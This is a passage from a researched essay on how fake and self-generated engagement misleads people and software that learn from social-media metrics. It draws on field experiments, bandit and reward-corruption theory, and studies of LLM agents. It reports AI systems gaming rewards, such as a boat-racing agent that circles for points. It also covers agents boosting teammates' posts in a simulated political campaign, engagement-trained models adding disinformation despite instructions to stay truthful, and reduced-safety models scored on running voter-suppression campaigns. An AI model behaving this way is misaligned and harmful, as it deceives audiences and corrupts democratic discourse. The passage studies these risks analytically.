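In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) added votes to comments on a news-sharing site that resembles Reddit. They manipulated 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. A single added upvote raised the likelihood of positive ratings by 32 per cent and the final rating by 25 per cent on average. An added downvote had no comparable effect, because other users corrected it. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this path dependence, meaning that the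 final rating depends partly on how it started.

On Reddit, the effect was smaller and less consistent. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, gave randomly chosen new posts an upvote, a downvote or nothing, and recorded the scores of 93,019 posts four days later. After subtracting their own vote, they found that the posts they had upvoted still scored 11 per cent higher on average and were about 25 per cent more likely to reach a score of 2,000.

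In a parallel test on 96,486 comments, an upvote produced no reliable gain in average score, but a downvote cut the final score by 37 per cent. This contradicts the earlier finding that users correct unfair downvotes. The difference may come from how the sites sorted content. Reddit moves high-scoring posts and comments up the page and low-scoring ones down, so the readers who would have corrected an early downvote may never see the comment. The site in the 2013 experiment sorted by time alone.

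Votes take little effort to give, so the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and his colleagues also tested money and signatures. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes their field experiments on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) reports that early help generally led to more success, but doubling the help did not double the success. The people who started with very little gained the most.

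The test closest to politics used 200 petitions. The team added 12 signatures to half of them. After two weeks, those petitions had gained an average of 2.32 further signatures and the others 1.74, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 400 of their own petitions about economic inequality, which started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. One stranger signed 321 of them, so the clearest results leave out everyone who signed more than once. Petitions that started with 5 signatures then gained an average of 0.47 signatures, compared with 0.81 for those that started with 59. It took about 150 added signatures to attract one real one.

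### The number and the place in the feed

The signatures probably achieved so little because the researchers designed the test so that every petition stayed well below the level at which Change.org would have put it on its home page or its list of popular petitions. The extra signatures could influence people who had already found a petition, but could not bring it to anyone new.

More recent work also suggests that a post's position matters more than its vote and comment counts. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts and asked which posts they would like to read. The same post appeared at different positions for different people, with its counts either visible or hidden. Moving a post from the top of the feed to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people chose it by about 40 per cent. Showing the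 counts made no significant difference. Counts might matter more in an ordinary feed, because every post in this study was already popular, so a high count did not set any of them apart.

*Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens after a post moves up on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In 2022, the researchers gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions, and they tracked 22,856 questions, each from a different user. Four weeks later, the upvoted questions averaged about 12 more views than the others, which averaged 75. Among the 18,564 questions that had no answer at the start, an upvote raised the chance of getting one by about eight percentage points. Those answers were genuine engagement, even when a fake upvote had helped attract them.

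The second upvote made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. The votes also made recipients 12.9 per cent more likely to answer somebody else's question within four weeks, and 6.3 per cent more likely to ask another of their own. By 12 weeks the first effect had halved and the second had almost disappeared.

Reddit awards from strangers did not make people post more, or bring their later posts more votes and replies, in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave awards to randomly chosen users, either from an account that looked human or from an obvious bot, and followed 2,442 people, some of whom received nothing. People told by the bot that they had won a lottery posted slightly less, but the study made so many comparisons that this could be chance. The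 researchers measured recipients' later activity and the response to it, not how the post with the award fared, so the study doesn't contradict the experiments with votes.

### Comments that attract attention and lose support

Fake comments, unlike bought likes, can agree or disagree with a post. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) tested supportive and hostile comments on about a million Facebook users. They advertised posts by Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation. Some users saw posts with two supportive comments already in place, some saw two hostile ones, some saw one of each, and a control group saw none. Real users had written the comments during an earlier campaign.

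Having any comments raised engagement by 13 per cent, from a base of about one user in 200. Most of the increase came from people clicking to expand the post, which they did before they could see what the comments said. Compared with no comments, hostile comments raised reactions, replies and shares by about 43 per cent and clicks on the link by 15 per cent, while supportive comments had little effect on either.

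In a separate survey experiment, Donati and Song showed people similar posts and comments and gave them a chance to donate to the organisation. Hostile comments cut donations by 7.2 per cent and made people's views on the issue less progressive. The hostile comments that increased engagement on Facebook therefore seem to have damaged the cause. The two experiments involved different people, so they do not show that the Facebook users who clicked changed their minds.

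The short, cheerful comments that High Five wrote under its own videos were supportive, and supportive comments brought in few extra reactions or shares on Facebook. Hostile comments from other people's bots could bring in more real people and leave them less persuaded. Software that judged messages by engagement would count such an attack as a success, even if it ignored every bot, because the extra engagement would come from real people.

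### Why subtracting the fakes is not enough

Suppose the tram campaign tries two new messages, one about noise and one about parking. Without bought likes, noise would get 40 likes from residents and parking 35. The campaign buys 100 likes for the parking post, which moves it up the feed, and ten more residents see it and like it. The posts now show 40 likes for noise and 145 for parking. A careful analyst subtracts the 100 bought likes, gets 45 for parking, and wrongly concludes that residents prefer it. All 45 likes are from residents, but ten of them were added only because the bought likes made the post more visible.

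The size of this error depends on how many real people each fake like attracts, which varied widely between experiments. If the bought likes worked like the signatures on Change.org, 100 of them would attract less than one resident, and subtracting them would be almost exactly right. On Reddit, one early vote raised posts' final scores by 11 per cent. Subtraction is probably safe when a platform shows the number of likes but does not use it to rank posts, and unsafe when it does.

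An analyst can't correct for the real engagement that fake likes attract by subtracting a fixed amount per fake like, because the effect varies. Doubling the early help did not double the result in van de Rijt's experiments, and the second vote on Stack Overflow had no detectable additional effect. The effect also differed between posts and comments on the same site. Researchers can estimate it because they choose at random which posts get the votes, but a campaign that buys likes for its favourite messages has no comparable posts without bought likes.

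None of these experiments bought thousands of likes for political posts, as an influence operation might. A larger purchase is more likely to push a post over some threshold for recommendation, but the platform is also more likely to notice it. It is unclear which effect is usually stronger.

An investigator can still subtract fake likes to measure how far a post travelled. If 100 of a post's 145 likes are fake, then 45 real people responded, but that figure does not measure how appealing the message was.

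### When platforms remove the fakes later

Platforms remove some fake engagement, so a total can become more accurate with time. But most bought engagement arrives within three days, and the NATO researchers were still seeing some of it disappear over the following weeks. The tram campaign chose between taxes and shops at the end of the first week, when the shop message had 140 likes, 80 of them bought. If those likes were on X and lasted as well as the engagement in the 2025 purchases, about 35 of the 80 would be left after four weeks, giving the shop message 95 likes to the tax message's 60. The correction would have come after the campaign had written its ten extra posts about shops, and it would have been too small to change the choice.

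Partial removal can also create false differences between posts. At the 2025 rates, a campaign that bought 1,000 likes on X and 1,000 on Bluesky would have about 430 left on X and all 1,000 on Bluesky a month later. Anyone who compared the two posts then might think Bluesky's users had liked the message more. Complaints can have the same effect. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues sent TikTok a sample of their posts, the fake activity disappeared from those posts but stayed on the rest.

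Even removing all the fake engagement would not restore the count that a post would have had on its own. Wachs and colleagues deleted all their voting accounts several months after the Stack Overflow experiment, which removed every vote they had added. They say that this left "no long-run distortion", which is true of the votes, but it did not remove the answers and views that those votes had helped to attract. In the parking example, a platform that removed all 100 bought likes would still show 45, the same misleading total that the careful analyst reached by subtraction.

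When a platform later removes fake likes, the correction can help an automated campaign only if its software checks old posts again. A program that saved only the first week's total would miss the drop. One that checked again could still mistake the drop for people changing their minds, because platforms do not usually disclose which likes they have removed.

Investigators have the reverse problem, because they often see posts after platforms have removed fake engagement. The total they see may be lower than the one the operators saw when deciding what to post next, so a post that now shows almost no engagement could have looked like a success at the time. This gap has probably widened as platforms have become better at removing fake engagement. In the 2024 NATO tests, the typical platform still displayed more than 90 per cent of the fake engagement four weeks after the purchase, and the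 total changed little after the first week. This is no longer close to true on X and YouTube.

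## How fake engagement misleads a system that learns from it

The reply count under a post adds up four numbers:

*observed replies = real replies + self-engagement + purchased engagement + outside bot engagement*

A campaign that ranks its messages by total engagement gets the right order only if the three fake terms don't change it. This depends mostly on how evenly the fake engagement is spread across the messages, and much less on how much of it there is.

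Suppose the tram campaign hands its testing to software, which posts two messages many times each. Message A earns 20 real replies per post on average and message B earns 30, a gap of 10. Replies vary by chance, and a common model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. The variances of independent counts add, so the gap between one post of B and one post of A has a variance of 20 + 30 = 50 and a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. In a single comparison, A would get more replies than B by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

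If each post also gets about 200 fake replies, varying independently in the same way, the averages become 220 and 230 and the expected gap is still 10. But the variance of the gap rises to 220 + 230 = 450, giving a standard deviation of about 21, and A gets more replies in 31 per cent of single comparisons. Averaging over more posts reduces the noise, but with nine times the variance, the software needs nine times as many comparisons. If it waits until the expected gap is twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb, it needs 2 comparisons without the fake replies and 18 with them.

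Finally, if A gets 220 fake replies and B gets 200, the posts show totals of 240 and 230, and A leads by 10 even though B is the better message. The table shows the chance that B is ahead on average after a given number of comparisons.

| Fake replies per post | 1 comparison | 18 comparisons | 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 200 for each message | 67% | 98% | over 99.9% |
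| 220 for A, 200 for B | 31% | 2% | under 0.1% |

More posts bring the software closer to the right answer if fake engagement is spread evenly across them, but if it is uneven, the software assigns more confidence to the wrong answer as posts accumulate.

### Known, even and uneven fakes

If the operator knows exactly how many replies on each post are fake, and the fakes attracted no real people, the operator can subtract them and the software again needs only 2 comparisons. With only the averages, subtracting 220 from A and 200 from B restores B's lead, but the software still needs about 19 comparisons because the number of fakes varies from post to post.

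Fake replies spread evenly across both sides of the comparison cancel out, so the operator doesn't need to know how many there are. They still delay learning, and the delay depends on how much their number varies. If a seller delivered exactly 200 replies every time, there would be no delay. If deliveries typically differed from 200 by 50, instead of by 14 as in the Poisson model, the software would need 202 comparisons. Real deliveries can be more erratic than that, as they were in the 2014 like-farm experiment.

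If the weaker message gets more fake replies than the stronger one, the ranking reverses once the difference exceeds the real gap. Here that takes a difference of more than 10 replies, or 5 per cent of the fakes. A smaller imbalance delays the correct ranking. With 5 extra fake replies for A, B's lead shrinks to 5 and the software needs about 73 comparisons. A message that real people liked ten times as much as its rival would still rank first, so fake engagement mainly makes it harder for a campaign to choose between messages of similar quality.

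A campaign can in principle know its self-engagement exactly and its purchased engagement roughly, but it has no record of engagement from outside bots. That engagement is also likely to be uneven across messages, because many bots choose posts by their content. If a spam network replies to every post containing a certain word and only message A contains it, A gets extra replies every time. Software that learned from the totals would gradually use the word more often and attract more spam bots.

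### How an early lead can grow

In practice, the number of fake engagements may depend on the results, unlike in the discussion so far. A campaign may have its accounts boost whichever message seems to be doing best, and those boosts then count as further evidence that the message is doing well.

A Pólya urn is a simple model of this loop. The urn starts with 2 red balls for A's first two replies and 3 black balls for B's first three. Each step draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Each draw represents the software choosing which message to boost with a reply from one of its own accounts, with odds set by the reply totals so far. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at a random level. Starting from 2 and 3, A ends up with more than half of all replies 31 per cent of the time. If the campaign waits until the messages have 20 and 30 real replies before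 it boosts either, A's chance falls to about 8 per cent.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses this kind of urn to study software that sends police to areas where they have recorded crime before. Officers find crime only where they go, so their records confirm the software's earlier choices. When two areas have identical crime rates, the software settles on a random split of officers and never learns that the rates are the same. When the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, it ends up sending every officer to the area with the higher rate.

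That last result describes the very long run. With rates this close, recorded crimes must grow about 2,000-fold before the first area's tally halves relative to the second's, so early luck would dominate for any realistic period. The result is also less worrying for a campaign than for a police force, because Ensign and colleagues want to distribute officers in proportion to crime, whereas a campaign wants to find its best message and drop the rest. This loop would eventually favour B if the counts were accurate, but with uneven fakes and totals of 240 and 230 per post, it would favour A.

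Crimes that residents report enter the records no matter where the police are, which weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. According to the paper's formula, if these reports carry a tenth of the weight, the area with the 10 per cent rate gets about 38 per cent of the police, although it has 48 per cent of the crime.

Real replies that arrive without any boosting also help correct a campaign's error. Suppose that for every 50 real replies, 20 to A and 30 to B, the software adds 400 fake ones, split in proportion to each message's total so far. A's share drifts back towards the correct 40 per cent, but slowly, because only one new reply in nine is real. In this urn model, the remaining error shrinks as the total number of replies raised to the power −1/9, so halving it takes 512 times as many replies. The correction is weaker still if the platform promotes popular posts, because a boosted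 message then attracts more real people too.

### Account reach and rare successes

Even without fakes, engagement is hard to learn from when messages come from accounts of very different sizes. The "Fish Food" tweets are an example, since their views probably depended mostly on who posted them. In the same report, OpenAI drew a similar lesson from a romance scam in which targeted advertisements seem to have been a key driver of engagement.

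In the running example, suppose half the campaign's accounts are small and bring a message a tenth of its average replies, while the other half are large and bring 1.9 times the average. Even if the software assigns accounts to messages at random, the variance of the gap rises from 50 to about 1,100, and the software needs about 44 comparisons, more than twice the delay from 200 even fakes. If the software instead gives its largest accounts to whichever message is ahead, differences in reach also bias the comparison, and filtering out fake accounts would not remove that bias.

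Rare successes can mislead the system in a different way, because they may be due to luck. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), a paper on forecasting how far tweets spread, separates skill (the appeal of the content and of the person posting it) from luck. If luck dominates, even a reliable estimate of a post's quality is a poor predictor of how far it will spread, and one viral post is weak evidence that its message was good.

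Suppose message A takes off in 2 of every 1,000 posts and message B in 3. B takes off 50% more often, the same ratio as before, but by the same rule of thumb the software now needs about 20,000 posts of each message to detect the difference. Successes were about as rare for the Chinese unit with over 50,000 posts, so it would have had just about enough data to compare two such messages and far too little to compare ten.

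### Bandit algorithms with corrupted rewards

Computer scientists study a more general version of this problem, called the multi-armed bandit after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and shifts towards those with the best results so far. It partly avoids the urn's trap because it compares the average reward per attempt and keeps trying options it is unsure about. Theorists measure its performance by regret, the reward it loses by not choosing the best option every time. Posting A instead of B loses 10 real replies, so posting A 1,000 times would give a regret of 10,000. With accurate feedback, good algorithms keep regret roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so regret roughly doubles between a thousand rounds and a million.

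One standard bandit method, active arm elimination, tries every option in turn and permanently drops an option once it trails by more than chance is likely to explain. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, point out that a few false results at the start can make this method drop the best option for good. They had click fraud and fake reviews in mind. In their model, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an adversary can change them before the algorithm receives them. The largest change in each round, summed over all rounds, cannot exceed a budget *C*.

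Their solution is to run several copies of the elimination method at different speeds. A copy that acts in only one of every *C* rounds, chosen at random, encounters about one unit of corruption on average, however the adversary distributes its budget. Because this slow copy is dependable, the faster copies must reject any option it rejects. The algorithm does not need to know *C* in advance. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the corruption adds at most *KC*/Δ to its regret when there are two options, where *K* is the number of options and Δ is the gap between them.

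Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, improved the bound with an algorithm that never drops an option permanently. It works in periods of increasing length, tries poor-looking options a few times in each, and uses only the previous period's results. A burst of false results therefore does limited damage. The extra regret is at most about *KC*, which is no longer divided by the gap. For two options whose rewards differ by one thirtieth, each unit of corruption adds about 2 to this bound, compared with 60 in the earlier one.

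No algorithm can avoid a loss that grows with the amount of corruption, *C*. Lykouris and colleagues give an example in which one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the adversary makes them look identical for the first *C* rounds. Any algorithm can only guess until then, and loses *C*/2 on average. This loss is measured in true rewards, which is the right measure for a campaign that wants to reach voters rather than bots. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) proves a similar lower bound for a broader class of problems. In that class, each unit of corruption can do more damage when successes are rare, because the adversary has fewer successes to hide.

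Standard algorithms fare much worse. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker can make any ordinary low-regret algorithm choose badly in a constant fraction of rounds, using corruption that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) calls one widely used family of algorithms "intrinsically brittle" for this reason.

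In most of this work the attacker alters genuine feedback, which fake accounts can't do. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) limits the attacker to adding fake interactions of realistic size, and finds that a small number can still strongly bias an algorithm that does no filtering. But these are all deliberate attacks on the algorithm. A seller of likes wants to fill an order, and a spam bot's owner wants traffic. Neither is trying to make the tram campaign choose the wrong message, so the worst-case results probably overstate the harm each ordinary fake reply does.

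### Why the guarantees become empty

The guarantees are useful when corruption is a small part of the feedback. In one hard case that Gupta and colleagues describe, with two options and 10,000 rounds, their algorithm does about as well as it would without corruption if *C* stays below roughly 70, or less than one per cent of the number of rounds, again ignoring constants. If a campaign adds fakes to every post, its total corruption has no such limit because it grows with each post.

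Dividing all reply counts by 300 makes them nearly always fall between 0 and 1, so that the theory can apply to messages A and B. With the uneven fakes, *C* is more than 700 after 1,000 posts, and the guarantee limits the extra regret to some multiple of 1,400. But on this scale the campaign could lose at most 33 even if it posted A every time, so the guarantee is true but too loose to be useful. Posting more doesn't help, because the bound and the worst possible loss both grow in proportion to the number of posts.

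A simpler method that Lykouris and colleagues analyse, for cases where *C* is known, shows why. After *n* tries of an option, the method adds *C*/*n* to the margin of error. If *C* is fixed, this addition shrinks towards zero as the tries accumulate. But if every post brings about 0.7 units of corruption, the addition never falls below about 0.7, which is far larger than the 0.033 gap the software has to detect.

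The algorithm may still work even when its guarantee is empty. With 200 fakes on each message, *C* is almost 700 after 1,000 posts, nearly as high as in the uneven case, yet the software would find the better message after a few dozen comparisons. This is because *C* measures the amount of corruption, regardless of whether it favours any message. More recent theory has the same limitation. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) lets the corruption depend on the option just chosen, which fits self-engagement well because a campaign's accounts reply after the software has picked a message, but its guarantee still depends on a total corruption budget.

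Other work assumes that a fixed share of observations is bad. In *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) use the example of a survey of academic salaries in which some people misread the question. If salaries range from zero to a million dollars and a tenth of the answers are wrong, the wrong answers can shift the average by about $100,000. The median, or middle value, moves much less, so the researchers compare options by their medians.

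Comparing medians doesn't always reveal the best option. Altschuler and colleagues calculate how far contamination could move each option's median, and subtract both shifts from the true gap between the medians. If the result, the "effective gap", is zero or less, no amount of data can identify the best option. In the running example, contamination that could take any value would have to affect about 41 per cent of posts to close the gap between A and B. The fakes in that example instead affect every post, but by a limited amount. Altschuler and colleagues also note that the medians stay in the right order if the contamination is the same for every option, which corresponds to fakes being spread evenly.

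Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, present an algorithm that can handle any share of contaminated feedback below one half, provided it is given an upper limit on that share. They prove that without such a limit, nobody can construct a valid confidence interval for an option's true average. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) also assumes an upper limit. A campaign with no idea what share of its feedback is fake therefore can't tell from that feedback how far to trust its conclusions.

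### The value of an independent check

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied the same difficulty in software agents that learn from rewards. In one of their examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. They distinguish the true reward (winning) from the observed reward (the score), and ask when an agent can learn the true reward from the observed one.

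A system that learns from corrupted rewards can't be sure of doing well without some assumption about the corruption. The proof pairs every possible world with another in which good and bad outcomes are swapped but the observed rewards are the same, so an agent that does well in one must do badly in the other.

Fake replies can hide which of two messages, A or B, gets more real replies. In one case, A averages 20 real replies and 220 fake ones. In another, it averages 40 real and 200 fake. B averages 30 real and 200 fake in both, so it is the better message in the first case and the worse one in the second. A's total averages 240 either way. If real and fake replies are independent Poisson counts, their sum is also a Poisson count, so A's total varies in the same way in both cases. No analysis of the totals can therefore tell the two cases apart, however long the campaign runs.

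An agent can do badly even when it knows that its rewards may be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues analysed an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. In some cases they constructed, it does almost as badly as possible, even though only two situations are corrupt and good outcomes are plentiful. With ten situations that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.9 out of a possible 1 at every step. These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't estimate how common they are.

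The proposed remedy is to let the agent learn about a situation without being in it. Normally the agent learns a situation's reward only by being there, so it has nothing to check a falsely high reward against. It can learn the true rewards if it can observe each situation from a vantage point known to be free of corruption. Otherwise, it can observe the situation from several vantage points and accept the reward that most of them report, but it needs at least five if two may be corrupt. Views, likes and replies on a post would not count as three separate vantage points if one seller supplied all of them. An editor's decision to publish an article is separate from those counts, although it measures a different kind of success.

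Rangi and colleagues calculated how many times a bandit algorithm must check the true reward to recover fully from contaminated feedback. The average number is surprisingly small and grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, however much contamination there is, though it is higher when the options are similar. But a learner with a fixed limit on its checks can't guarantee full recovery from unlimited contamination.

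The result suggests that the lack of an independent check matters more than the number of fakes. It also assumes that a check always reveals the true reward. For a reply on X or Facebook, only the platform can come close to doing that.

### Could a capable AI model the contamination?

A capable AI wouldn't have to accept every reply as real. It could read the replies, check the profiles behind them and compare their timing, and it would have a record of what its own accounts had done. The mirror-image argument applies to software that receives only engagement totals, whereas an AI agent can receive these details too.

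This is a good objection, and it is decisive for some campaigns. If all the fake engagement comes from accounts that the AI runs, its log is enough to identify the fakes. An imperfect detector can also work. Suppose the AI recognises 95 per cent of fake replies and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of real ones. In the uneven case, A keeps 30 replies (19 real and 11 fake) and B keeps 38.5 (28.5 real and 10 fake), so B is ahead again.

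But the correction depends on the detector working equally well on both messages. If it recognises only 90 per cent of A's fakes, 22 of them are still counted, and A leads by 41 to 38.5. The detector's accuracy could plausibly differ between the two messages because they may attract different bots. The AI could measure this difference only if it knew for certain the origin of some replies to each message. Replies from its own accounts would be a poor substitute, because strangers' bots may behave quite differently.

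*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) shows that when most of the data may be false, the best a learner can do in general is produce a short list of possible answers. If a quarter of the replies come from real residents who care about parking, the rest could come from three equally large groups of bots that seem to care about noise, taxes and shops. The replies alone may not reveal which group is real, but a small amount of verified data can. Earlier methods produced only rough answers for such lists, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) is about making them more precise. A learner would still need trusted data to choose among them.

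A more intelligent AI would still lack the platforms' records of who is behind each account. It also could not observe how many real people would have replied without the fakes.

The strongest part of the objection may be that the AI has general knowledge about people. Having been trained on a lot of human writing, it might correctly suspect that residents care more about message B, whatever the totals show. But in the pair of worlds with identical totals, the totals could never provide evidence for or against that suspicion. If the AI began 70 per cent sure that A's lead was fake, it would still be 70 per cent sure after ten thousand posts. It might still choose the right message because of what it knew before the campaign started.

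## Simulations and tests of AI agents that seek engagement

In a simulation, researchers can trace every like to its source and decide what the AI agents learn about that source. This lets them see how the agents use engagement figures and whether those figures included fake engagement. The drawback is that the audience usually consists of AI models too.

### Ten agents promoting a candidate

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a small version of X with 50 agents, all running on the same language model. Ten were told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 American election. Half of the ordinary users leaned towards the campaign's position and half against it. In each of 50 rounds, the agents received recommended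 posts and information on how their earlier posts had performed, and could then post, comment, re-share or follow.

The researchers ran three versions of the campaign, three times each. In the first, the campaign agents knew the goal but not who else was working towards it. In the second, they had a list of their teammates. In the third, they also met every five rounds to review engagement figures and propose tactics. A separate agent then merged their proposals into five ranked strategies.

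| | Goal only | Teammates named | Regular meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Campaign agents' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

An agent that chose whom to re-share at random would pick a teammate about 18 per cent of the time, because 9 of the other 49 agents were teammates. The campaign agents picked teammates 82 per cent of the time, even without a list of them. They may have recognised one another by the hashtag, which no other agent knew at the start.

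Telling the agents who their teammates were had nearly as much effect as holding meetings, and Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's allies is enough to produce coordination. They write in the main text that no version gave the agents explicit guidelines for coordinating, but in an appendix they describe the prompt that named the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the agents coordinated partly because they were told to, and knowing their allies may not have been enough.

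The feedback in this simulation was almost certainly contaminated by responses from the campaign's own agents. Orlando and colleagues do not mention removing teammates' responses from the figures that the agents reviewed, and their averages allow a rough estimate of the share. In the goal-only version, a campaign post and all the responses that followed it came to 3.84 posts on average, so each campaign post drew 2.84 responses. Ordinary users gave it 1.08 of those, which leaves about 62 per cent for the campaign's own agents. The same calculation gives 58 per cent with teammates named and 57 per cent with meetings. These estimates assume that both averages cover the same posts and are probably a little high, since some of the remaining responses may be from ordinary users responding to one another.

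The agents acted on these figures. One explained that it wanted to re-share a post because "it has already gained engagement from several teammates". In the meetings, agents repeatedly recommended boosting posts that were already doing well, including teammates' posts. This is the loop in the urn model, where an early lead attracts boosts that enlarge it. But Orlando and colleagues did not run a version with teammates' responses removed, so nobody knows whether figures without them would have led the agents to better messages.

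Ordinary users re-shared more when the campaign was better organised, but they did not comment more. The campaign's audience became no more diverse, so the extra re-shares seem to have come from much the same people.

Some features of the simulation would not carry over to a real platform. The campaign controlled a fifth of all accounts, so its own responses made up a larger share of the total than they would on a post that thousands of strangers had seen. On the other hand, the recommendation system drew half its posts from accounts an agent followed and half at random from the rest, so a boosted post gained no extra exposure. Self-engagement would distort the results more on a platform that promotes popular posts.

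### Training on a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied models that learned from an audience with no fake accounts. They had a small language model, either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, write two social media posts about the same news article. Twenty simulated users, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a different persona, commented on the posts and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the posts that most users had chosen. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the users' comments. They repeated the experiment with sales pitches and election statements.

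The second method worked best for Qwen's social media posts. Simulated users preferred the trained model's post to the original model's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. The figure for Llama was 52.4 per cent. El and Zou describe the Qwen result as a 7.5 per cent "engagement boost", but they measured which of two posts a simulated reader preferred, not likes, shares or replies.

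After training, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for Qwen but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent for Llama. In one false post, a model changed a reported death toll of at least 78 to 80. The same training raised the share of election statements containing disinformation by about a quarter in both models, to 7.2 per cent for Qwen and 6.4 per cent for Llama.

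El and Zou's summary pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but their tables show that these figures come from different models. The 4.9 per cent gain was Llama's. Qwen, whose disinformation rose by 22.3 per cent, gained only 2.4 points in vote share.

Even so, El and Zou's results suggest that genuine feedback can also cause problems. Every response came from the audience that the model was supposed to please, but in most of the tests the model developed behaviors that nobody had asked for, despite instructions to stay truthful. An influence operation may not mind falsehoods, but it would object if its software gradually replaced the client's message with whatever readers enjoyed more. Removing fake accounts from the data would not prevent that.

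El and Zou tested their results on people only for sales. In 925 choices between two product descriptions, people preferred the trained Llama model's description 520 times (56 per cent). This is good evidence that the gain in sales appeal carries over to people. It provides little evidence about political posts, and preferring a description is closer to giving a like than to changing one's vote.

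### Evidence and forecast in the paper on AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in the journal Science in 2026, goes much further than these experiments. Its 22 authors predict that groups of AI agents may run millions of small tests comparing messages and spread the winners "at machine speed". They also suggest that agents could infer from engagement how people intend to vote.

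The evidence they cite covers three developments, none of which involves a campaign that changed course because of live engagement. Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Russian Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect the articles as training data.

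The paper's main example of a past operation is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm active on Twitter during the 2016 American election. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper uses this to illustrate how cost and slow iteration limit campaigns run by people. Another possible explanation is that posts by strangers rarely change votes, in which case faster iteration would help much less.

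The paper calls the harms it describes "conditional claims", and its forecast about self-optimising swarms applies only if they have "sufficient signals". Such signals can be scarce. The network of AI accounts that Clemson University exposed in 2024 received about one like or repost for every 23 posts. At that rate, a campaign comparing two messages would need to post each about 1,150 times to find out that one draws 50 per cent more responses than the other. A million posts would be enough for roughly 430 such comparisons, assuming that every response is real.

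A swarm might also make its own feedback less reliable. The authors expect swarms to like posts to make a narrative seem widely supported, and they warn that floods of AI content could drive real people away from social media. Both would increase the share of fake engagement in the feedback a swarm learns from.

### What counted as success in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic has tested whether its models could run an entire influence campaign by themselves. It publishes the results in system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities and risks. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test on a simulated set of social media platforms with moderation and other obstacles. The model had to run one campaign to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting and another to inflame social divisions. Anthropic used versions with reduced safety training to measure the model's ability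 rather than its willingness.

By July, Anthropic had changed the test. The model now runs a campaign over several simulated weeks, with tools for getting accounts, posting and tracking metrics. The environment bans accounts and limits how fast the model can act. Anthropic runs each campaign eight times at each difficulty level and reports the median score at the hardest one.

| Model, with reduced safety training | How Anthropic scored it | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
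|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Share of 70 criteria met | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Share of 70 criteria met | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Points out of 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Points out of 32 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Points out of 32 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

These scores measure how well the model carried out a campaign, not how many people it persuaded. In an April post about elections, Anthropic wrote that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had completed more than half the tasks. Mythos Preview passed half only when its results from the two campaigns were averaged, at 50.8 per cent, and Anthropic judged that it still needed substantial human direction for most steps.

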